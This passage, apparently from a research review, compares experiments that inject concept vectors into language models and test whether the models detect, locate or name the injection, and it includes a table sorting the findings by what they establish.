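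These findings do not contradict the positive results. Ferrara's models had at most 15 billion parameters, and most of the interventions did not represent a concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found almost no detection in a larger model until they changed the prompt. Ferrara's result does show that models of this size do not routinely report disturbances to their computation when asked.

### Information about the injection, its content or neither

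The table sorts the main findings by what they establish. "Not tested" means the experiment could not have revealed such information, not that the information was absent.

| Finding | Presence or position of the injection | Its content |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey: Opus 4.1 reports and names a concept in about 20% of trials | Yes | Yes, but the active vector may supply the word |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues: "yes" rises from 0.8% to 39.9% | Yes | Not tested |
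| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues: choice among nine concepts | Not tested, because "no injection" is left out | Yes, for some concepts |
| Hahami and colleagues: yes-or-no logits | Yes, but equally on unrelated questions | Not tested |
| Hahami and colleagues, Rubin and colleagues: naming the altered sentence | Yes | Not tested |
| Lederman and Mahowald: detections followed by "apple" | Yes | No |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*: answers of the base model | No | Not tested |
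| Ferrara: yes-or-no answers | No, although probes find it in the states | Not tested |

The best evidence that a model's answers carry information about an injection comes from asking it to locate the sentence that received the injection. Accuracy on this task is high, and a preference for "yes" cannot explain it. The best evidence that answers carry information about which concept was injected comes from a choice among nine concepts, where the vector is removed before the question is asked and the answer is a number from a shuffled list. This second body of evidence concerns a layer shortly before the output, and it is strong for only a few of the concepts.

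Mutual information does not depend on how the information reaches the answer. If an active vector makes "ocean" the most likely next word, the answer carries information about the injected concept, just as it would if the model had recognised the concept and reported it. Removing the vector early, shuffling the labels and resetting particular components rule out some of these explanations, which higher mutual information alone could not do.
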